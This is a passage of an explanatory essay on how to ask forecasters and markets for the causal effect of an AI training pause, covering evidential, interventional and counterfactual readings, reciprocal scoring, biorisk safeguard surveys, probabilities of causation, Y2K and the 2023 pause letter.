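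Private information is easier to deal with, at least in principle. The government could remove the bias by publishing the test result before trading begins. Letting officials and AI company employees trade could also remove it without publication, but this might break the law or their contracts, and the prices would reveal the result. The bias would return if ministers withheld even one alarming briefing, because a pause would again be evidence of danger.

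Traders also have little incentive to correct the price of a contract that is conditional on an unlikely policy. FutureSearch forecast a 1.5 percent chance of a US pause. If a contract conditional on that pause costs 50 cents and is 10 cents too cheap, the expected profit from buying it is 0.15 cents. Leaving the 50 cents in a bank for a year at 4 percent interest would earn 2 cents.

Paying interest on bets would help draw money into long-term markets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports an experiment in which traders who earned no interest put 16.9 percent of their wealth into long-term markets and 74.9 percent into short-term ones. The long wait distorted final prices by only 0.72 percentage points, about a tenth of what theory predicted. Low participation may be the greater danger, because thin markets are easier to manipulate.

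Paying interest doesn't help if traders don't expect to collect their winnings. Suppose they value a dollar after a catastrophe at a tenth of a dollar without one. Even if they believe the interventional risk is 8.4 percent with a pause and 14 percent without, they will pay only 0.9 cents for the contract on a pause and 1.6 cents for the one on no pause. If a pause also made catastrophes milder, so that a dollar afterwards was worth a fifth of its usual value, the first price would rise to 1.8 cents and the pause would look more dangerous even though it is safer. If the catastrophe is human extinction, both contracts are worthless because nobody would be left to collect.

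Traders could bet on a billion-dollar disaster instead, since nearly all of them would survive it. But a pause might affect the risk of such a disaster differently from the risk of extinction. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having experts forecast a proxy, so that the decision-maker can then choose without a lottery. The result of an unfinished safety test might serve as the proxy, because people will learn it with or without a pause. Traders could then honestly price the chance that the test raises an alarm, but the government would still need its own estimates of what a pause would do after each possible result.

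Chen and colleagues also consider paying a single expert to recommend an option, which doesn't require a lottery. A government could promise an adviser a fee if no catastrophe happens by 2040. With the running example's beliefs, the adviser has a 91.6 percent chance of the fee if the government pauses and an 86 percent chance if it doesn't, so the adviser expects to earn more by recommending a pause. The fee is due only if there is no catastrophe, so the adviser never has to collect it after one.

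The government can't tell from the recommendation how much safer a pause would be. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when an expert's report determines the decision, the decision-maker can get an honest estimate only of the recommended option's expected value. The adviser could honestly report the 8.4 percent risk with a pause, but the government couldn't reward an honest estimate of the 14 percent risk without one. It needs both estimates to calculate the pause's effect.

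## How can forecasters be asked for the effect of a policy?

A government that can't get both risk estimates from a market or a paid adviser can ask forecasters directly. Their answers will depend on how the government words the condition. Suppose nobody has seen an alarm yet, and the 20 percent chance of one in the running example covers the coming year. The government asks, "How likely is an AI disaster that kills a million people?" and then has to say what forecasters should assume about a pause.

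### Four ways to word the condition

The simplest condition to give forecasters is "if a pause occurs". Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) warn against this form in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using the example of a face mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who expects politicians to mandate masks only if many people are dying will predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if convinced that mandates save lives. For a pause, this wording gives the figures of 22.3 and 10.2 percent.

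The condition "if a pause is imposed for reasons unrelated to new evidence" should produce an answer of 8.4 percent. But a forecaster could take it to mean that there is no new evidence and answer 3 percent, the risk when a pause begins without an alarm. The condition also rules out only new evidence as a reason for the pause, so other reasons can still affect the answer. Someone who thinks that only competent governments would pause without an alarm will give a lower figure partly because of that competence.

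The comparison figure needs the same care. Karger and colleagues suggest subtracting the forecast conditional on the policy from an unconditional forecast. In the running example, the unconditional forecast of 11.9 percent already includes some cases with a pause, so this method gives an effect of 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.6. They acknowledge the problem in a footnote and describe a version that also asks about the outcome without immediate implementation. That version still allows for a later pause, so the question should specify how long the government goes without one.

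The phrase "given today's level of alarm" covers only the alarms that people know about when they answer. If the pause could begin at any time in the coming year, a forecaster will still infer that an alarm probably came first, and the answer goes back up to 22.3 percent. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking about a policy that the government implements immediately, with all else equal in the short run, which leaves no time for an alarm to come first. Secret evidence is still a problem, because a government that stopped AI training tomorrow without explanation would probably know something the forecaster doesn't.

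A full scenario can specify much more, for example that the United States and China have negotiated for a year, that no serious AI accident has happened, and that in March 2027 the two countries begin a two-year halt with inspections. The forecaster should also see a matching version in which the talks fail because of a scandal unrelated to AI. Both versions include the year of diplomacy, so the difference between the forecaster's two answers leaves out most of the benefit of having governments that can negotiate.

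| Wording | Risk with a pause, running example | Confounders it removes | Confounders it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If a pause occurs" | 22.3% | None | All of them |
| "If a pause is imposed for reasons unrelated to new evidence" | 8.4%, or 3% if misread | Alarm | Other reasons for a pause, such as competent government |
| "If a pause occurs, given today's level of alarm" | 22.3%, or 8.4% if the pause starts at once | Alarms already known | Later alarms, secret evidence, competence |
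| Full scenario, with and without the pause | 3% if it rules out an alarm, 30% if it includes one | Whatever both versions specify | Whatever they don't mention |

A forecast based on a scenario applies only to the circumstances the scenario describes, and if the description is vague, forecasters have to fill in the details themselves. In the survey of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, "pragmatic mitigations" meant "cost-effective, reasonable interventions", according to MIT Sloan, so each expert had to decide which interventions qualified.

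One compromise is to ask forecasters the same question under several assumed causes of the policy. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, part of FutureSearch's documentation, gives the example of asking when the US government will lift a restriction on an AI model, first assuming that officials made a sincere mistake and then assuming a genuine risk of foreign access.

### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch's main remedy is to tell its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and about to influence the decision. It does this for what it calls a *decision forecast*, in which the user supplies an outcome and a set of options, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000 to an organisation. The forecaster's standpoint is then close to that of the legislator who is still making up her mind and so doesn't treat her vote as evidence of an alarm.

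The instructions also tell the forecaster to count all the consequences of each option, including how other people respond to it. For a pause, those responses would include any acceleration by foreign companies, which a forecaster told to assume "all else equal" might ignore.

According to FutureSearch, the forecasts are causal only if four conditions hold: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to undo. Grants usually meet all four, because the grant-maker has the application, decides in the current funding round, and can't easily get the money back.

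A national pause does badly on each of them. Hundreds of legislators and a president would have to agree, so the forecaster would wonder what united them and again think of a shock. A senator could give the forecaster the text of the bill, but not the contents of classified briefings or the private intentions of colleagues. Congress may take months to vote, and a treaty could take years. Neither result of a vote is final, because a later Congress could repeal the pause and a rejected bill could return the next month.

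Executive action by a government comes closer to having a single decision-maker. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. A company's chief executive deciding whether to stop a training run could meet the first three conditions. But in the unilateral pause that Irving defends, the company resumes training if its rivals don't pause too, so the decision is easy to undo.

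The policymaker in FutureSearch's example could instead ask how backing the bill would change the risk, since that is the choice she has. Suppose her support raises the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, whether or not there has been a shock. In the invented model that reproduces the 62 and 8 percent, imposing a pause lowers the risk by about 2.3 points, so her support lowers the risk by about 0.02 points. This is the right quantity for her decision, but few forecasters could distinguish it from zero.

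FutureSearch, which did not fix its pause example, calls its approach "not grounded in theory but in practice". It cites its forecaster's track record and the reasoning it has observed in decision forecasts. But a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the forecaster estimates effects well, and a model's bad estimate can come with reasons that sound causal.

### Scoring a forecast when only one branch happens

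Tournaments usually score forecasters by comparing their answers with events. If governments pause, nobody learns what would have happened without a pause, and the score for the other branch can reward the wrong answer. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for none. Suppose a question counts only if a pause occurs. Catastrophe follows 22.3 percent of the pauses in the running example, so a forecaster who answers 8.4 percent does worse on average than one who answers 22.3 percent, by

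(0.223 − 0.084)² = 0.019.

The Brier score therefore penalises forecasters for giving the interventional answer, even when the government has asked for it.

Checking conditional forecasts against the one outcome that occurs can reveal little, as forecasts about the 2020 US presidential election show. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of five national indicators for 2022 and 2024, conditional on whether Donald Trump won. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* assesses the 2022 results. Trump lost, so only the forecasts for a loss could be checked, and two of the five did better than chance. Forecasters had expected between 100,000 and 300,000 COVID-19 deaths, but about 750,000 people died.

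The forecasts for the two branches were mostly similar. Forecasters expected the United States to rank 19.9th in the World Happiness Report if Trump won and 18.4th if he didn't, and it ranked 15th. The post argues that when the error is larger than the gap between branches, we should suspect that the gap is noise. This warning is sensible, but an error that affects both branches equally cancels when we subtract one forecast from the other. For example, new variants of the virus might have killed more people than expected under either president. Even perfect forecasts would not have isolated a president's effect, because voters are probably more likely to re-elect a president when the country is doing well.

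A computer simulation can be run both with and without a policy, so forecasts for both cases can be checked. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 AI models written reports on simulated worlds and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each world up to 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers to estimate the true probabilities.

In a strategy game, the researchers told models a fact about the future and asked for a new forecast, which is an evidential question. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount, and on average their accuracy didn't improve. In an epidemic simulator, models predicted infections if 25, 50 or 90 percent of the population received a vaccine on day 21, which is an interventional question. All 23 models that answered every question did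 better than a baseline forecast that left out the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better.

However, the researchers introduce the simulated vaccine themselves, regardless of whether infections are rising. Nothing confounds vaccination with the outcome, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would distinguish the evidential reading from the interventional one. Testing that would require simulating governments that respond to rising infections, and asking the model both questions about the same policy.

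### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*, which doesn't require waiting to see what happens with or without the policy. Forecasters with strong records work in separate teams, and each earns more the closer their answers are to the other team's median. If they expect the other team to be careful and well informed, they can best predict its answer by estimating the true one.

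Reciprocal scoring was first tested on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities, such as temperatures and oil prices, for the end of the month. Those whose pay depended on matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as those whose pay depended on matching the actual outcomes, and more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes.

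In the study of COVID-19 policies, two teams of about a dozen forecasters made estimates over two weeks in August 2020. They estimated how many Americans would die of the disease that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies. Eleven of these were single measures and two were bundles.

The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical order. They expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last, perhaps because the forecasters doubted that any vaccine could save many lives before the end of the year.

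Agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, because the scheme paid them to agree and they could read the same published research. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. Karger and colleagues also compared the ranking with later research. Some of the ranking matched, including the low position of bans on large gatherings. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The orders in those studies were often less strict than the one in the question, so the comparison doesn't show whether the forecasters were wrong.

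In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15 percent on average.

Reciprocal scoring would be less likely to keep forecasters honest about a pause. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters who do the work expect one another to reach the same answer, but specialists and superforecasters often disagree widely about AI risk. Someone who believes the risk is 20 percent but expects the other team's median to be 1 percent would earn more by reporting 1 percent. Reciprocal scoring also can't correct a badly worded question. If both teams read "if a pause occurs" evidentially, they will agree on 22.3 percent and win prizes for that answer.

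### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked about safeguards in a way that removes one important confounder. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This rise is evidential, because passing the test shows what AI can do but doesn't itself cause an epidemic.

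To ask about safeguards, the researchers first fixed how capable AI was. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, they told participants to assume that AI had enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make living influenza virus. Participants then estimated the risk with and without two sets of measures:

- AI companies keep the weights of their leading models private and add protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety rules.
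- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

In the 50 percent scenario, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent without the measures and 0.4 percent with both. AI is equally capable in the two cases, so the difference can't be due to safeguards being a sign of weaker or stronger AI. This makes a causal reading, in which the measures remove about two-thirds of the risk, much more plausible here than for the 62 and 8 percent figures. That reading still requires assumptions about why governments acted. Experts would give too high a risk with safeguards if they imagined that governments had introduced screening after an attempted attack, and too low a risk if they imagined unusually competent governments.

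Separating capability from safeguards also makes the answers easier to update. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Readers can give more weight to the dangerous scenarios without asking the experts for new estimates, as long as the earlier date doesn't change the risk within each scenario.

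Parry, Williams and colleagues later tested whether experts could predict a causal effect in this field. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they surveyed 77 forecasters before the results of a randomised trial came out. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some using only the internet and others also using language models.

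| | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians imply a benefit of 15 points, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their forecasts implied a benefit of 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8. A forecaster can therefore be very wrong about both branches and still estimate the difference between them no worse than others do. All the groups overestimated the difference, even though the trial's design was clear and left no confounder. Better wording can make clear which effect forecasters should estimate, but they may still estimate it badly.

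### Forecasts that change the decision

A government might read a forecast and pause because of it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies such *performative* forecasts, which influence the outcomes they predict. Suppose a government will pause if and only if forecasters put the overall risk above 10 percent. Any single figure they publish will be wrong, because a figure above 10 percent leads to a pause that lowers the risk to 8.4 percent, while any other figure leaves the risk at 14 percent.

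Publishing a figure for each branch solves the problem, because 8.4 percent with a pause and 14 percent without one are correct whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general when the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. A path stays open if, for example, companies read the forecast, expect a pause and rush to train larger systems first, because the forecast then affects the risk whether or not the government pauses.

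As in the choice between solar and wind power, a forecaster can still gain by lying. Suppose the government now pauses only if the forecasts imply a reduction of at least 10 percentage points. The honest forecasts are 14 percent without a pause and 8.4 percent with one, a reduction of 5.6 points, so the government wouldn't pause and the forecaster's average Brier penalty would be 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120. If the forecaster raises the no-pause forecast to 20 percent, the government pauses, and the average penalty falls to 0.084 × 0.916 = 0.077 because catastrophe is rarer with a pause and so easier to predict. Nobody can check the 20 percent forecast, since it applies only if the government doesn't pause.

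Boeken and colleagues propose paying the forecaster mainly for good outcomes, like the adviser whose fee depends on avoiding a catastrophe, plus a bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be small enough that it doesn't make a worse option attractive. Even then, the forecast for the option not chosen goes unchecked. Alternatively, they propose estimating the forecaster's error from repeated outcomes. This requires at least two results for each option, so it might work for a hospital but not for a worldwide pause.

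Reciprocal scoring avoids this incentive because the payment doesn't depend on which branch happens. But forecasters who want a pause, or want to prevent one, can still exaggerate.

### A template for both readings

An organiser can ask forecasters for the beliefs that make up "the risk given a pause" instead of asking for that risk directly. The organiser first defines the terms. In this example, the pause is a two-year, government-enforced halt on training the most capable systems, starting on 1 January 2028. A catastrophe is an AI disaster that kills at least a million people between then and the end of 2037. A moderate alarm is an AI accident that kills 10 to 999 people by the end of 2027, and a severe alarm is one that kills 1,000 to 999,999.

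1. How likely is each level of alarm?
2. At each level, how likely are governments to begin the pause?
3. At each level, suppose governments are evenly split and a coin toss starts the pause, which they enforce as they would any other. How likely is a catastrophe?
4. At each level, suppose the coin toss prevents the pause and no other pause follows before 2038. How likely is a catastrophe?

One forecaster might give these invented answers:

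| Worst alarm by the end of 2027 | Chance of this level | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Moderate | 10% | 20% | 22% | 45% |
| Severe | 10% | 80% | 32% | 70% |

Multiplying the first two figures in each row gives the share of all worlds that have both that level of alarm and a pause. These shares are 4, 2 and 8 percent, or 14 percent in total. The evidential reading weights the risks by these shares:

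P(catastrophe | pause) = (0.04 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.22 + 0.08 × 0.32) / 0.14 = 22.3 percent.

The interventional reading uses the adjustment formula, which weights the same risks by the chance of each level of alarm:

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 7.8 percent.

The same steps give 10.2 percent for the evidential risk without a pause and 15.5 percent for the interventional one.

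If we merge the moderate and severe alarms into one category, we get back the running example, with interventional risks of 8.4 percent with the pause and 14 percent without it. The evidential figures stay the same. The broader category leaves some confounding in place, so the pause appears to reduce the risk by 5.6 percentage points instead of 7.7.

The evidential calculation assumes that, at a given level of alarm, the risk is the same whether governments choose a pause or a coin toss starts it. The organiser can check this by asking another group questions 3 and 4 without the coin toss. If this group's answers differ from the first group's, it probably has a confounder other than alarm in mind, such as competent government. The organiser should then use the answers without the coin toss for the evidential reading and the answers with it for the interventional one.

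By January 2028, the forecast of the alarm and one of the three forecasts of a pause will have resolved. At most one of the six risk forecasts will ever resolve, and the organiser could use reciprocal scoring for the others.

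## Can we tell afterwards whether a pause helped?

Suppose governments begin a two-year pause in January 2028, and by the end of 2037 no AI disaster has killed a million people. Supporters will say the pause worked, and opponents will say nothing was going to happen anyway. To settle the argument, we would have to know whether such a disaster would have happened without the pause.

Neither the evidential nor the interventional reading answers this. In the running example, the risk given no pause is 10.2 percent, but that describes worlds where governments didn't pause, and most of those had no alarm. The risk if somebody prevents a pause is 14 percent, but that is an average over all 10,000 worlds, including many that we can now rule out. Also conditioning on what we know doesn't help. The evidential probability becomes undefined, because no world has both a pause and no pause. The interventional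 probability becomes zero if we prevent a pause and also condition on there being no catastrophe.

The counterfactual reading uses what happened in the actual world to estimate the risk in a different one. With Y(no pause) for the outcome there would have been without a pause, it is

P(Y(no pause) = catastrophe | pause, no catastrophe).

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and information from lower levels is generally not enough to answer a question at a higher one.

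| Level | Question | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How likely is a catastrophe if I learn that there is no pause? | 10.2% |
| Doing | How likely is a catastrophe if somebody prevents a pause? | 14% |
| Imagining | There was a pause and no catastrophe. How likely is it that there would have been one without the pause? | 19–48% |

To answer a question at the third level, Pearl starts from a structural causal model and takes three steps:

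1. Update the probabilities of the random disturbances on what actually happened.
2. Replace the equation for the policy.
3. Predict the outcome from the new equation and the updated disturbances.

In the equations given earlier for the running example, a catastrophe occurs if a random number, u₃, is below the risk for that combination of alarm and pause. The first step is to work out the possible values of u₃ in the 1,088 worlds with a pause and no catastrophe. In the 700 that had an alarm, u₃ must be at least 0.3, because otherwise a catastrophe would have occurred. In the other 388, it must be at least 0.03.

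Next, we replace the equation for the pause with "no pause occurs", which raises the risk to 50 percent after an alarm and 5 percent without one. A catastrophe now happens in the 200 alarm worlds where u₃ is between 0.3 and 0.5 and in the 8 no-alarm worlds where it is between 0.03 and 0.05. That is 208 of the 1,088 worlds, or 19.1 percent.

The pause suggests that there was an alarm, which raises the estimated risk without a pause from 14 to 37.1 percent. The lack of a catastrophe suggests that u₃ was high, which lowers the estimate to 19.1 percent.

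### Why a perfect experiment isn't enough

Under these equations, a pause can prevent a catastrophe but never cause one. Other equations fit the same risks. For example, a pause might stop accidents at the leading companies but drive some work into secret projects, which have accidents of their own. In a model of this, a catastrophe occurs under a pause if u₃ is above 0.7 after an alarm, or above 0.97 without one. The risks under a pause are still 30 and 3 percent, but the catastrophes occur in different worlds than before. For every 100 worlds with an alarm, the two models give these results.

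| | Pause only prevents | Pause prevents some and causes others |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with or without a pause | 30 | 0 |
| Catastrophe only without a pause | 20 | 50 |
| Catastrophe only with a pause | 0 | 30 |
| No catastrophe either way | 50 | 20 |

If an experimenter tossed a coin in each of a million alarm worlds to decide whether there was a pause, they would find a risk of 30 percent with a pause and 50 percent without one, whichever model was true. To tell the models apart, they would have to see the same world both with a pause and without one. Drug trials have the same limit, because no patient can be in both groups.

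Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much we can still say. They define two quantities:

- The *probability of necessity* applies when a cause and an outcome have both occurred. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause.
- The *probability of sufficiency* applies when neither has occurred. It is the probability that the outcome would have occurred if the cause had been present.

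Here the cause is the absence of a pause and the outcome is a catastrophe. Necessity is the chance that a pause would have prevented a catastrophe that happened without one. Sufficiency applies when there was a pause and no catastrophe, and is the chance that a catastrophe would have happened without the pause.

The lowest possible values are

necessity ≥ [P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe | do(pause))] / P(no pause, catastrophe) = (11.92 − 8.4) / 8.8 = 40 percent,

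sufficiency ≥ [P(catastrophe | do(no pause)) − P(catastrophe)] / P(pause, no catastrophe) = (14 − 11.92) / 10.88 = 19.1 percent.

Sufficiency can be at most (14 − 8.8) / 10.88 = 47.8 percent. Necessity can be as high as 100 percent, because in the second model a pause would have stopped every catastrophe that happens without one.

| What happened | Question | If a pause never causes a catastrophe | Full range |
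|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, no catastrophe | Did the pause prevent one? | 19% | 19–48% |
| No pause, catastrophe | Would a pause have prevented it? | 40% | 40–100% |
| No pause, no catastrophe | Would a pause have caused one? | 0% | 0–7% |

All these figures depend on the assumption that, at each level of alarm, the governments' choice is independent of how the world would respond to either policy. This assumption would be false if, for example, governments paused mainly when they learned from secret briefings that a pause would work.

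Tian and Pearl call the assumption behind the third column *monotonicity*. It gives exact answers, but *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) warns that it may not hold in practice. Monotonicity is doubtful for AI, given the worries about secret projects and catch-up growth.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that measuring a third variable can narrow the range. In the running example, separating the worlds by whether there was an alarm leaves the overall limits at 19 and 48 percent, but the limits for a particular case depend heavily on the alarm. The chance that the pause prevented a catastrophe is between 29 and 71 percent if there was an alarm, and between 2 and 5 percent if there was none.

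The formulas require both the interventional risks and a record of what people chose and what followed. The evidential data that mislead someone choosing a policy therefore become useful afterwards. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over Mr A, who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who weren't, so the manufacturer argues that the drug adds very little risk. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 2 in every 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 in every 1,000 of those who refuse it.

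According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. But 14 in every 1,000 patients already refuse the drug and die. They account for all the deaths in the first figure, so nobody who chooses the drug would have died without it, and the drug certainly killed Mr A. From the trial alone, we would have calculated only a 12.5 percent probability that it did.

Courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk, because the probability of necessity is then above 50 percent, assuming no confounding. In the running example, going without a pause after an alarm multiplies the risk by only 1.7. A court using this rule would not hold a government responsible for failing to pause, although the probability that a pause would have prevented the catastrophe could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

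### What should we hold fixed?

Philosophers had theories of counterfactuals long before Pearl's. In 1968, Stalnaker proposed that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the possible world most similar to ours where A happens. Lewis's 1973 theory is similar but allows several worlds to tie for most similar, in which case B has to happen in all of them.

Kit Fine soon objected that "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" could well be true, even though a world where the button fails and life goes on is much more like ours than a world in ruins. The same problem would make every successful pause look pointless, because if no catastrophe has happened, the most similar world without a pause seems to be one where no catastrophe happened either.

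Lewis answered in 1979 by specifying which similarities matter. The closest world without a pause shares our exact history until shortly before the decision. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as a few neurons firing differently in one senator's brain, and afterwards events follow the usual laws of nature. Rough resemblance to our world after that point matters little or not at all.

Pearl's second step has much the same effect. Replacing the equation for the pause corresponds to the small miracle, and the alarm stays as it was. But Pearl's method also holds fixed any later event that the policy doesn't influence. Suppose an earthquake destroyed several chip factories during the pause and slowed AI progress for years. It would have happened without the pause too, so we should include it when we imagine that world, and the pause then deserves less credit. Lewis's ranking gives a less clear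 answer if the later event is a matter of chance. In an example of Sidney Morgenbesser's, a person declines to bet on a coin that then lands heads. Most people agree that the person would have won by betting on heads, which assumes that the coin would still have landed heads.

Someone might instead reason backwards from the missing pause to its likely cause, which philosophers call *backtracking*: "Governments paused because of the alarm, so if they hadn't paused, there would have been no alarm, and we would have been safe." In an example Lewis discussed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for a favour today, Jack would refuse. Someone who backtracks would argue that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

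Lewis accepted that people sometimes speak this way, but thought that the standard reading of a counterfactual keeps the past as it was. When we know that there was an alarm and no catastrophe, holding the alarm fixed gives at least a 29 percent chance that the pause prevented a catastrophe, while backtracking to a world with no alarm gives 5 percent. Backtracking answers a different question, about what the absence of a pause would have been evidence of, because it removes the danger along with the pause.

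We can't always avoid backtracking completely. If a pause passed by one vote, we need only imagine that a senator missed a train. If it passed by 80 votes, no small change just before the vote would defeat it, so we may have to go further back and imagine a less frightening accident or a distracted press. Historians can reasonably disagree about how far back to go.

The theories also disagree about chance. Pearl's steps treat u₃ as a fixed but unknown fact. Tian and Pearl say that this assumption suits machines and patients better than economies, where new shocks keep arriving. If u₃ would have been drawn again at random without a pause, a quiet outcome is evidence only about the alarm, and the risk without a pause is 34 percent. On Lewis's theory, it would then be false that there would have been a catastrophe without the pause, because one happens in only some of the closest worlds. Stalnaker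 held that a single world is closest, though it can be indeterminate which one. On either view, we could say that the pause had lowered the chance of catastrophe, but perhaps not that it had prevented one.

### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the faults. When very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger.

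Both sides should have expected a quiet New Year, one because the repairs had worked and the other because there had been little to repair, so it could not show who was right. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin had a better argument from countries like Italy, which had done much less and also had few serious failures. This comparison with an untreated group has the usual weaknesses. Countries that depended most on computers had the most reason to spend money on repairs, which is confounding by indication. Countries that spent less also benefited from the others' spending, because software companies sold their repaired products everywhere.

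Engineers got better evidence by setting the clock forward on unrepaired systems and watching what happened. Some faults also escaped repair, including one in Sheffield that gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome. This is good evidence that some repairs prevented failures, although it doesn't show that all the spending was worthwhile.

Nobody can test an AI system that was never built, so an argument about whether a pause helped could go on for a long time. A Manifold market lets people bet on a similar question in advance: *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* In July 2025, traders gave a 15 percent chance to an international moratorium, 30 percent to benign superintelligence, and 42 percent to an AI winter. All bets are cancelled if humanity is extinct. The market's premise is that continued development would "by default"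 end in existential catastrophe, so it has no option for a moratorium that turned out to be unnecessary. The payout also depends on the opinions of people in 2035, who won't have seen what would have happened otherwise.

### Inventing the control group

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived into the 1990s if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think it would have, and liberals that it wouldn't. As Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Counterfactual History*, the answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used as an item on a questionnaire measuring ideology.

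The experts agreed that Reagan could easily not have been president, since a gunman nearly killed him in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have followed. Tetlock compares such judgments to experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group." People don't notice that they are inventing the data, because "we'd still have a Soviet Union" feels to them like a statement of fact.

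He also found that people disagree about how far history would have diverged if one event had gone differently. Some think that if Hitler had died in the First World War, the Second would not have happened. Others think another nationalist would have taken his place and led Europe into a similar war. People could disagree about a pause in the same way. Someone who thinks that competition drives AI development will expect the effects of any delay to disappear within a few years, while someone who thinks that particular people and decisions shape it will expect lasting effects.

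Some such judgments are still useful. In a discussion at Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that air accident investigators can't predict the next crash, but they can say that replacing a faulty speed sensor will make crashes rarer, and their record is good. They can test the sensor separately. Claims about a pause are likewise easier to check when their parts can be tested separately.

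### The pause that nobody imposed in 2023

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). The pause would not have covered other research or products already for sale, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It never happened, and six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI.

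No AI disaster has killed a million people, so a pause wasn't needed to prevent one in the years that have already passed. That doesn't prove the signatories wrong about later years. If the catastrophe is human extinction by 2100, we don't know the outcome yet, so there is little evidence for the first of Pearl's steps, which is to update on what actually happened.

The second step is hard because it isn't clear what small change would have produced a pause in 2023, when no parliament was close to passing one. If we imagine that GPT-4 had frightened the companies into stopping, we have backtracked to a world where GPT-4 was more dangerous. If we imagine that they agreed to the request, we also have to decide whether their competitors abroad would have joined them.

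For the third step, people rely on the same theories they held beforehand. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* raises the problem of catch-up growth, and someone who shares that worry will imagine a sudden jump when the six months ended. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He knows more about later models than anyone did then, so his view deserves more weight than a forecast from that year, although he also runs a company that would have had to pause.

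Whether the letter helped is a separate question. The organisers' anniversary newsletter, *A pause didn't happen. So what did?*, reports that the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. But the European Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the letter, so its passage is weak evidence of the letter's influence.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

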